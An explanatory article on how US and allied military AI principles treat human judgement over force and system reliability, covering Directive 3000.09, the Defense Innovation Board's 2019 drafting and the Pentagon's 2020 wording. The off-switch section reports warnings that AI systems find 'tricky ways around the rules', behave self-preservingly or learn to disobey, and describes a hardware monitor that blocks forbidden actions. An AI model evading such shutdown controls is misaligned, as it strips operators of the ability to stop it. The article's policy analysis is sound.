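# Human judgement and reliability requirements in military AI principles

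## What military AI principles are and the terms they use

Military AI principles are official statements by defence ministries, alliances and groups of states about how armed forces may build and use artificial intelligence. They often require people to exercise judgement over the use of force, meaning that a person assesses whether force should be used, possibly well before an attack. They also often require systems to be reliable, meaning that they perform as required, without failure, under stated conditions. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war, defines military AI to include logistics, surveillance and cyber operations as well as weapons and decision-support software. Most of the debate, however, is about attacks.

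### One attack, step by step

On 14 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, allied aircraft bombed vehicles on the roads around Djakovica in Kosovo. A committee working for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, later reconstructed the events. At about 10:30 aircrews saw a line of burning villages spreading south-east, and a pilot found three vehicles near the newest fire. They were dark green and uniform in shape, so the pilot identified them as troop carriers and concluded that Yugoslav forces were about to burn the next house. An F-16 bombed the lead vehicle at about 11:10. More aircraft arrived, and one crew noticed a large convoy on a main road. NATO had verified it as military by 12:16, and aircraft bombed it at 12:19. Around 12:40 someone questioned whether the convoy was military, because Serb convoys were not usually that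 large. At about 13:00 an order went out to suspend attacks until someone could verify the target. The convoys contained refugees, many of them on tractors, and some 70 to 75 people died.

Finding, identifying, deciding, striking and assessing all appear here. They overlap, as they usually do, with crews still striking while others assessed. Armed forces have their own names for these steps. US joint forces use "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", according to *Targeting at Machine Speed*, a Modern War Institute article by a retired US Army targeting officer.

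In 1999 the pilots identified the vehicles with the naked eye from 15,000 feet. Software can now be used at every step. Pattern-recognition programs can search imagery and sensor feeds for vehicles or anything unusual, which covers finding and much of identifying. At the deciding step, a program can propose courses of action or search for reasons not to strike. For example, Palantir, a US software company, sells the US Air Force an application with optional AI that scans data for signs of civilians at risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Optimisation software can match weapons to targets and time the strike, and image analysis can estimate the damage afterwards.

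It is hard to say whether any of this would have helped at Djakovica. NATO said that the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the eye. A program working from the video might have flagged the tractors. It might also have labelled them as military, giving crews who already expected to see troop carriers another reason to believe that label. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* also warns that where several programs feed one decision, an error in one can spread through the rest.

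### Weapons, software and the "loop"

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the order to attack to people. Such software can pick out relevant information, forecast events such as troop movements, and recommend actions, according to Blanchard and Bruun (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), AI-based systems of this kind are fully integrated into current conflicts, mostly in planning, targeting and evaluating attacks.

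Under the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. For example, if an officer picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks and fires a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance, because a person chose that group. A weapon sent out to hit any tank of a certain model that it meets is autonomous, because a model of tank is a class of target, and under the directive's definitions choosing a class does not count as selecting a specific group.

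Neither definition mentions AI. Blanchard and Bruun note that some people class landmines as autonomous weapons, although a mine needs no computer. Governments worry about the combination of autonomy with machine learning, which could let weapons operate in cluttered, changing places and find and attack individual people.

The practical difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is how a mistake turns into harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. But the same machine can fall into either category. The US Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

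CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be widened to cover software that assigns targets to a fleet of drones, because such software can "select and engage" targets. That seems right for software that sends drones to strike without anyone approving the targets, which the paper expects to happen soon. If an officer approves each strike, the software is still formally decision support, though that doesn't settle how much control the approval provides.

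People also describe these arrangements by the operator's place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and firing. A human is in the loop when the system doesn't fire until that person acts. A human is on the loop when the system fires by itself but the person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system fires and nobody can intervene. For example, a Patriot operator is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop when watching auto-fire mode, because the operator can override it.

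The phrases are useful but imprecise. The Modern War Institute article would have commanders remain the "final arbiters of lethal force" and calls this human-on-the-loop decision-making, but by the ordinary definition, someone with the final say over each strike is in the loop. The phrases also don't describe how well the person is doing the job, since an operator who approves every recommendation without looking is still in the loop.

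### The three law-of-war rules

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on conduct in armed conflict. It contains no special rules for AI, but the ICRC's submission to the UN takes the position that it still restricts the technology, because the legal duties fall on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, whatever tools they use. Most of the restrictions come from three rules, whose best-known written form is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

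Distinction is the duty to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. According to the ICRC's online casebook, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. A weapons factory meets this test, but a school does not unless the enemy has turned it to military use.

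On 28 February 2026 US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026). The deaths alone do not settle whether the attackers broke the rule of distinction, which depends on what they aimed at and what they knew beforehand. Armies seldom publish this information, and four and a half months after the bombing the US Defense Department had issued no official statement. If the attackers believed the building was military, the legal question becomes how thoroughly they had checked.

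Checking is part of the rule on precautions in attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm looks excessive. Two days before Djakovica, a NATO aircraft launched a laser-guided bomb at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia, and a passenger train came into view while the bomb was in the air. The ICTY committee estimated that the crew had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and did not fault them for the first bomb. The bridge was still standing, so the crew came back and aimed a second bomb at its far end. By then the train had slid forward, and that bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. The committee was divided over whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb, but agreed that the tribunal should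 not investigate.

So the time available affects what is feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking targets cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. This is awkward for software whose main selling point is speed.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are also likely to be harmed. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. In 2006, Israel's High Court illustrated the rule with a sniper firing from his porch. Soldiers may shoot at him even if a civilian nearby might get hurt, but they may not bomb the building from the air and harm scores of residents and passers-by.

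Lawyers usually call this a judgement because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, Laurent Gisel's report of a 2016 meeting of some 20 experts, quotes an earlier finding that "the comparison is between unlike quantities and values". Both sides of the comparison are also forecasts. According to a paper on the rule by Chatham House (2018), the London policy institute, the person deciding must ask what harm the attack would cause and whether it is reasonably foreseeable. They must then weigh that harm against an advantage that may never arrive. The expected number of casualties does not settle the matter by itself. In 2010 Germany's federal prosecutor examined an air strike on fuel tankers and took the view that even dozens of expected civilian casualties would not have made it disproportionate,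 because it would destroy the tankers, kill senior Taliban and reduce the risk of enemy attacks.

The usual standard is what a reasonable military commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Gisel's experts disagreed about how subjective this standard is. One thought it was inherently subjective, while another objected that the law must aim for objective criteria and that nobody trains commanders to decide subjectively. The group's suggestions for making decisions more consistent included better training, access to military lawyers, and technology that helps calculate the expected harm.

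Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC accepts the results as one source among others. A program may well be better than a tired officer at the factual task of estimating how many people are likely to be in a building at noon. Much of the demand for human judgement comes from a different kind of question, which is whether attacking the target justifies endangering that many people.

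### Kinds of official text, and who can enforce them

The three rules are in a treaty, but most of the phrases about human judgement and reliable AI are in texts with less legal force. The difference matters when someone violates a rule or commitment.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified Additional Protocol I as of June 2025; the United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it. Core rules such as proportionality also bind states outside the treaty, because they are customary law, which grows out of the general practice of states. Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons before using them.

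States enforce treaties against other states mainly through pressure and legal claims. Criminal courts can try individuals, but the legal standard is higher. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty on which the International Criminal Court is based, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that the harm would be "clearly excessive". A state can therefore break the law of war without any of its soldiers being guilty of a crime. The ICTY committee found no recklessness serious enough for criminal charges at Djakovica, where dozens died, and recommended no investigation. There have been few convictions over the conduct of attacks. The ICRC's casebook suggests that one reason is that a court needs to know both sides' military plans, which neither side has to reveal.

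A statute is a law that a national legislature passes. Prosecutors and courts can enforce it against the people and bodies it covers, including soldiers and officials. A government that wants to change it has to persuade the legislature.

An internal directive is an order from a ministry's leadership to its own staff. Superiors enforce it by refusing to approve a weapon or by disciplining a subordinate, and outsiders can seldom challenge a breach in court. The leadership can also waive its own rules. Directive 3000.09 applies only to the US Defense Department, whose deputy secretary may waive the directive's special approval process for autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. The directive can also be changed without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to issue an update.

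Ethical principles are shorter and more general. The US Defense Department's list has five: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Such a list has no clear rule to enforce on its own, but a binding document can require people to follow it. Directive 3000.09, for instance, requires the department's staff to keep AI in weapons consistent with the five principles.

A political declaration is a public promise between governments that creates no legal duty. The United States launched one on the military use of AI and autonomy in 2023, and the international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain produced a "Blueprint for Action" in 2024. If a government breaks such a promise, the others can complain or withhold cooperation, but they can't take it to court. That is one reason campaigners and many states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They want the treaty to require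 "meaningful human control", which means that a person is truly in charge of an attack, with enough understanding, time and power to intervene.

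## How advisory bodies drafted the principles

Defence ministries often ask a panel of outsiders to propose ethical principles, and their own officials and lawyers then decide which words to keep. The best-documented case is the United States, whose five principles began with the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Defense Department but does not speak for it. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* describes the board's members as 16 technologists. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was the chair.

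### The protest at Google and the request to the board

In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive to pull the company out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone footage for possible targets. "Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that a dozen employees resigned and that Google decided not to renew the contract. Google also promised not to develop AI for weapons.

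In July 2018 the department asked the board to propose ethical principles for AI. According to Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019), Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the request because the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance like that it had met at Google. The board's executive director, Joshua Marcuse, told a reporter that the demand came from inside the department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and that Mattis gave it "full and enthusiastic" support. The two accounts are compatible, because Marcuse also expected a published list to ease the suspicions of potential partners, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019).

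The department also had no general policy on AI that was not a weapon, such as Maven, which sorted video for human analysts. Directive 3000.09 covered autonomy in weapons. The board's principles were therefore to cover everything from targeting software to personnel records.

### Fifteen months of consultation

The board planned to publish in June 2019 but finished in October. It held closed meetings with invited experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and meant to pair each with a public session. It could not hold the public session at Harvard because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the Federal Register, where the law requires the board to announce public meetings. So many experts accepted invitations to the Stanford meeting that the board split them into two groups.

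The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* lists a broad range of guests, including retired generals, Facebook's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, an ICRC adviser, and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, attended as research director of OpenAI, as did Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, whose report on the board appears above. The board attached one outside specialist, Heather Roff, to the project. She had written papers for UN delegates on "meaningful human control" and helped write the board's document.

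A government working group of about 25 organisations met monthly, with officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants critically examined a draft. The board also held a classified session in which participants challenged the principles, and a tabletop exercise that tested them on realistic scenarios. In total, it heard from more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments.

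The commenters disagreed with one another. According to CSET's *Ethical AI Standards for DoD Unveiled at Georgetown*, board member Michael McQuade said that the comments included the views of people who think "there is no ethical use of AI". The Arms Control Association asked for human control over all weapon systems, and for autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lost contact with their operators. A submission from the Australian National University (ANU) argued that some principles common in other organisations' lists should apply "quite differently, if at all, to Defense".

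The board accepted that last point in at least one case. It chose the word "equitable" over "fairness", which many AI codes use, because the US military tries to make fights unfair to its enemies. The board even wanted targeting systems to be biased towards identifying combatants correctly and away from harming civilians. It worried more about bias in office software. A program that recommends people for promotion, for example, could learn from past decisions to favour the same kinds of people.

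The board mostly left existing policy on lethal autonomy alone. It mentioned the calls for a ban in a footnote and pointed readers to an appendix on the law of war. It also wrote that "the use of force requires human deliberation", and recommended keeping Directive 3000.09's requirement that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It was more permissive about AI in general, accepting that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time because of the scale, speed and cost of the work. Schmidt sounded stricter in public, describing a limit that the principles do not contain. He said there was a line that should not be crossed, because crossing it would violate the idea of "a human in the loop", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

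### The vote and the off switch

The Defense Innovation Board had cut 25 draft principles to five by the time it met at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. Its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list 12 voting members, seven in the room and five on the phone. The agenda allowed half an hour for the AI principles, one of six items the board voted on that morning.

Most of the discussion was about switching systems off. The draft, as printed in Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*, said that AI systems should be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behaviour, but did not say who or what would switch them off. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist, warned that AI systems find "very tricky ways around the rules" and sometimes behave in self-preserving ways. He wanted a reliable off switch that either a person or an automatic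 mechanism could trigger. Some members thought the draft left too much to chance, according to Klare, and the board changed it to call for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The board then passed the amended list unanimously.

Because the amendment uses the word "or", a system with only an automatic cut-out would satisfy it, even if no operator could stop the system. The board explained in a footnote that it went no further because the military already uses weapons that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI "could constrain the Department". A fired shell, for example, cannot be recalled, but it does not form a new plan in flight. The board accepted in the same footnote that worries about AI systems learning to disobey commands are "not unreasonable".

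Milo Medin, a board member and Google vice-president, told reporters how such a switch might work. Engineers would add separate hardware, such as a dedicated processor, to monitor the main software and block any action on a forbidden list. This avoids relying on a faulty program to detect its own fault. It works best when the designers can say in advance what the system must never do, but Hillis complained that AI behaviour is hard to predict.

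The Defense Innovation Board also approved 12 recommendations, listed in the main text of its *AI Principles*. The first was to turn the principles into formal policy. The board also recommended a senior steering committee, training for everyone from new recruits to top leaders, better testing methods, and benchmarks that compare AI systems with people. It proposed sorting the department's uses of AI by risk, so that mature, low-risk tools could spread quickly while riskier ones got more scrutiny. The remaining recommendations concerned research, engineering, checks on whether the department was applying the principles, and an annual conference on AI safety.

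### What the Department changed

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles on 24 February 2020. All five kept the board's names, but the wording under each one changed. One trade publication still called the official list "just about identical" to the board's. The table shows the main differences, with the adopted wording taken from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

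| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | "minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" |
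| Traceable | "technical experts" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology | "relevant personnel" will have that understanding |
| Reliable | "explicit, well-defined domain of use"; tests of "safety, security, and robustness" | "explicit, well-defined uses"; tests of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; allow "human or automated" switching off | avoid "unintended consequences"; have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" |

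Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the "spirit and intent" survived, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. Changing "should" to "will" throughout strengthened the text by turning advice into a commitment. Elsewhere, the lawyers gave the department more discretion.

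**Responsible.** The department's most important deletion from the board's text is "outcomes". If a commander carefully uses a well-tested system for its approved purpose and it hits a bus full of civilians, the board's wording leaves some human being responsible for the deaths, while the department's leaves people responsible for building, deploying and using the system, all of which they may have done properly. The lawyers may have had a good reason for the cut, since the law of war judges commanders on what they knew at the time. The deletion also doesn't affect the United States' responsibility under international law. But one worry about AI in war is that a machine's mistake will be nobody's fault, and the board's text addressed that more directly.

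The change from "human beings" to "DoD personnel" has a similar effect. It names people the department can give orders to, which makes the duty easier to enforce, but it leaves out the contractors who write much of the software. The board had wanted clear lines of responsibility to start with vendors and contractors, before anything went wrong. It had also noted that the government protects some defence suppliers from liability when their products harm third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks.

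**Equitable.** The adopted text replaces the board's "avoid" with "minimize", which is weaker because it allows for some bias to remain, but more realistic, since the board said that all systems have some built-in bias. The adopted text is also broader. It covers any unintended bias, such as a maintenance program wrongly favouring one type of engine, whereas the board was concerned with bias that harms people.

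Shanahan cited the change to the "traceable" principle as going further than the board had. "Relevant personnel" can include the officer who acts on a program's output as well as the engineer who built it. That matters for attacks because an officer who doesn't know when a program tends to fail is badly placed to question it. The department still decides who is relevant and how much understanding is "appropriate".

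A domain of use includes the conditions in which a system works, while a use may be only a purpose. "Finding tanks in drone footage" is a use. "Finding tanks in daylight footage of open desert" is closer to a domain, and a program tested only there may fail in a snowy town. The department can include such limits when it defines a use, but the adopted "Reliable" principle does not require it to.

Replacing the board's word "robustness" with "effectiveness" suggests the same thing. An effective system does its job, while a robust one keeps doing it when conditions change. Even the board asked for robustness only within the domain of use, so neither text requires a system to cope with conditions that nobody planned for. The board also admitted that existing testing methods were insufficient for some kinds of machine learning.

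In the **governable** principle, the department removed "human or automated", which cut most of what the October amendment had added. The adopted phrase is nearly the same as the draft that some board members had found too weak. Shanahan told reporters that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. That is a fair reading of the text, which does not specify whether a person must be able to do it.

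The adopted text also dropped the word "escalatory". The board had worried that two sides' AI systems might react to each other faster than leaders could find a way to back down. It compared this to a stock-market crash, where exchanges automatically halt trading once prices fall past a set point, and suggested military equivalents of these halts, such as limits on the force a system may use. The adopted text still covers escalation because it applies to any unintended behaviour.

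The department followed the first recommendation by adopting the list, and assigned Shanahan's centre to coordinate its use. A Department of Defense (2021) memorandum on putting the principles into practice called for "responsible behavior, processes, and outcomes". This restored "outcomes" as a general aim, but the lawyers' wording of the principle itself did not change.

### A second American panel

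Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body that Congress set up in 2018 to advise on AI for national security and defence. The vice-chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, and other members came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell cloud computing. The commission met in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that its meetings had to be open.

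NSCAI's *Key Considerations* (July 2020) recommended practices that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and several other parts of government could use to develop and field AI responsibly. In its *Final Report* of March 2021, the commission addressed lethal autonomy more explicitly than the board had. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify one or that Russia and China would comply. It judged that properly tested autonomous weapons could be lawful if a human commander or operator authorised their use, and that the Pentagon's existing procedures were good enough to ensure this.

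The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. The idea already had support in the Pentagon. Robert Work and Jack Shanahan had both said in 2019 that they personally opposed giving AI control of nuclear launches. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the government promised to keep a human in the loop, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

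### Britain, France and the Netherlands

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up its AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. A senior civil servant in the ministry chairs it, and its outside members have come from universities, industry and civil society. The ministry asked the panel for advice on its AI principles, which the ministry published in 2022. The panel can't approve or block a weapon, and it has not published an opinion on lethal autonomy that could be compared with the ministry's policy. In 2023 a House of Lords committee, in its report *Proceed with Caution*, called on the ministry to expand the panel's remit.

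The armed forces minister, Florence Parly, inaugurated the French Defence Ethics Committee in January 2020 and asked it about autonomy in lethal weapons. The committee has 18 members, civilian and military, and publishes its opinions. In its 2021 opinion, it advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could act outside the control of the military command. It said France could use lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, on conditions that kept commanders in charge. The committee also wanted research to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against enemies with fewer scruples.

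The ministry readily accepted this. Parly had already said in April 2019, in the speech announcing the committee, that France would not leave decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. The committee worked out reasons and conditions for a position the minister already held.

The Dutch government consulted two standing councils, one on international affairs and one on international law, whose members include academics and former officials. In their joint 2015 report, the councils endorsed "meaningful human control" but interpreted it fairly broadly. People could exercise it in what the councils called the "wider loop", by choosing the target and weapon before launch, even if nobody could stop the attack afterwards. The councils advised against a moratorium and suggested revisiting the question after about five years. The government accepted most of their advice.

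When the councils returned to the subject in 2021, they were more willing to support regulation. They recommended a ban on fully autonomous weapons and international rules for partially autonomous ones, and the government agreed in 2022. The government's decision to ask again helped the councils do more than approve what a ministry was already doing.

### Do the panels legitimise decisions already made?

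Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, took part in the board's consultation. When the Pentagon adopted the principles, she called them "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. The timing supports the charge, since Project Maven was already running when the department asked for principles, and other companies had taken Google's place by the time it adopted them. The department asked the board how to use AI ethically, which assumes that the military will use it. The board wrote that its principles were not meant to "restrict the Department's capabilities". In 2020 the Pentagon asked Congress for $800 million for Maven and Shanahan's centre, according to *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020).

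Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers. He also said openly that the principles were helping to win back the technology industry. They can serve that purpose and still be sincere, since a company's engineers can hold the Pentagon to a public promise more easily than to a private one. The board can also point out that it invited people who wanted a treaty ban and changed a principle in public on the day of the vote.

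The critics have the better case on lethal force. Neither American panel proposed any new limit on autonomous weapons outside the nuclear field, and the one amendment the board made in public was largely gone four months later. Their case is weaker for the rest of military AI. Before 2020 the department had no general policy requiring staff to understand the AI they used or each system to have a defined use. Officials who want to delay a badly tested program can now cite the principles.

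Those officials can no longer turn to the panels that proposed it. The commission closed in October 2021, as Congress had planned, and Schmidt then founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory boards, and the department later merged the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board. The centre meant to coordinate the principles became part of a larger AI office in 2022.

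## What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires in US policy

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has required anyone who designs an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon for the US Defense Department to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Innovation Board recommended keeping this rule. The directive defines neither "appropriate" nor "judgment". The best official explanation of both is in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for states that discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

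### Who judges, what they judge, and when

The rule covers how a weapon is designed, but people may not exercise the judgement that the design allows. Separate rules in the directive therefore cover conduct. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when to fire. The military services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement. An officer who launches a well-designed weapon without thinking breaks the rule on care, but the weapon still meets the design rule.

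Under the policy, "commanders and operators" exercise this judgment. The U.S. Department of Defense defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, but does not specify how to divide that judgment between the two roles. A commander may make all the important decisions the night before and leave the operator only to launch the weapon. The phrase does not include the engineers who train a weapon to recognise tanks, though their choices affect what it hits.

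These people judge the use of force, which is broader than the choice of each target. Exercising that judgement also differs from controlling the weapon. In the 2018 paper, the United States gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises little judgement, if any, because they approve its recommended strikes by "reflexively pressing a button". Giving up control can also serve a person's intentions. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

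The aircraft example is persuasive for crashes because a pilot's wish to avoid a hillside doesn't change from one minute to the next. Targeting is harder because whether a commander wants to hit a particular truck may depend on who has just climbed into it.

The directive doesn't specify when a person must exercise judgement. According to the US paper, the wording reflects "a deliberate decision to permit weapons" that make their own targeting "decisions", so a person can exercise judgement before launch. The paper describes two ways to do this. A commander can confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews shell an area. Or engineers can fit the weapon with a sensor that detects a signal civilian objects don't normally emit, such as military radar frequencies. In both cases, a person has applied the rule of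 distinction in advance, and the weapon only has to stay inside the boundary or recognise the signal.

Proportionality is harder to settle in advance. A radar signal identifies the radar but not the family sheltering next to it, so the commander has to forecast where civilians will be for as long as the weapon is searching. To deal with this, the directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or request operator input. The US paper gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander has authorised an attack. Hitting the authorised target would then count as an "unintended engagement", the department's term for using force against something its people did not mean to attack. The directive sets no maximum, so the permitted period could be ten minutes or a month, depending on what the commander intended.

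### What "appropriate" leaves open

The United States calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon, type of warfare or function within a weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The paper's examples are Patriot, the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, which defend against incoming missiles and other projectiles. Such systems can hit a projectile faster and more accurately than a gunner could by hand. The government expected more such cases as the technology improved.

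The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate levels of human judgment." It does not specify how long a person must have to decide, what that person must know about the target, or which targets always need a person's approval. The department decides what is appropriate for its own weapons, and outsiders who disagree cannot cite a standard in the text.

There are good reasons for some flexibility. If a ship's crew under attack had to deliberate as long as officers planning a strike on a house, the ship might be sunk before they could respond. But the department could allow for this by setting different minimums for human judgment in different kinds of attack. It already makes similar distinctions when deciding which weapons need special approval.

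The surrounding rules also give the phrase some meaning. Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, see the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources. A weapon with a confusing display would break these rules even if Pentagon officials considered its level of human judgement appropriate.

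### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

US policy does not forbid autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose office handled the 2023 update, said, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive provides a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Weapons that an operator supervises and can stop are only one kind it recognizes, so a weapon that nobody can call back after launch may also be permissible if it stays within its limits and senior officials approve it.

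A Defense Department official nevertheless described the policy differently in June 2026, saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon. That would be a much weaker promise than most listeners would understand from the statement, since a landmine would also meet that standard.

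*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, found no reports that the US military had deployed fully autonomous weapons for offence, and no official statement that it hadn't. The directive does not require the department to announce which weapons it has approved.

### How the senior review works

Under the senior review, top defence officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The review doesn't apply to systems the directive doesn't cover, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and any system that is not a weapon. Targeting software that only advises people is exempt because it is not a weapon, unless it forms part of one.

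For weapons that the directive does cover, a flow chart helps officials decide whether the review applies. A weapon can skip it if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon?
- Will it work only as a semi-autonomous weapon, engaging targets or target groups that an operator has selected?
- Does it defend a base, ship or vehicle with people inside against sudden or massed attacks, by hitting objects under an operator's supervision?
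- Does it defend a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel by hitting objects under an operator's supervision?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

The exemptions for autonomous weapons apply when the targets are equipment or other objects, but not when they are people. A supervised gun that shoots down missiles heading for a base is exempt, but the same gun would need the review if the department wanted it to pick out approaching soldiers by itself.

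Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior US officer. They check that the design allows appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the plans for testing and for following the AI principles, along with a preliminary legal review. Research and early design come before this review, so engineers may have worked on a weapon for years before the officials first see it.

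The officials review the weapon again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. This time the department must show that the controls, training and doctrine let people exercise appropriate judgement. The officials also verify that lawyers have finished their review, that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Fielding includes using a prototype in real operations, but not in tests or exercises.

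An approved weapon must go through the review again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Somebody has to decide whether a change is substantial, and will have to do so repeatedly if developers update the weapon's software every few weeks. A working group of officials can advise on this and on whether a weapon needs the review at all.

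The military services submit weapons for review. When they classify a weapon as exempt, they need only document the decision and follow the ordinary procedures for buying weapons, so the three officials may never see it.

Any of the officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them for "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or put a time limit on the waiver. Under a waiver, the weapon must still allow appropriate human judgement, and the services must still have lawyers examine it, but the senior officials no longer have to verify either before soldiers use it.

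### What changed in 2023

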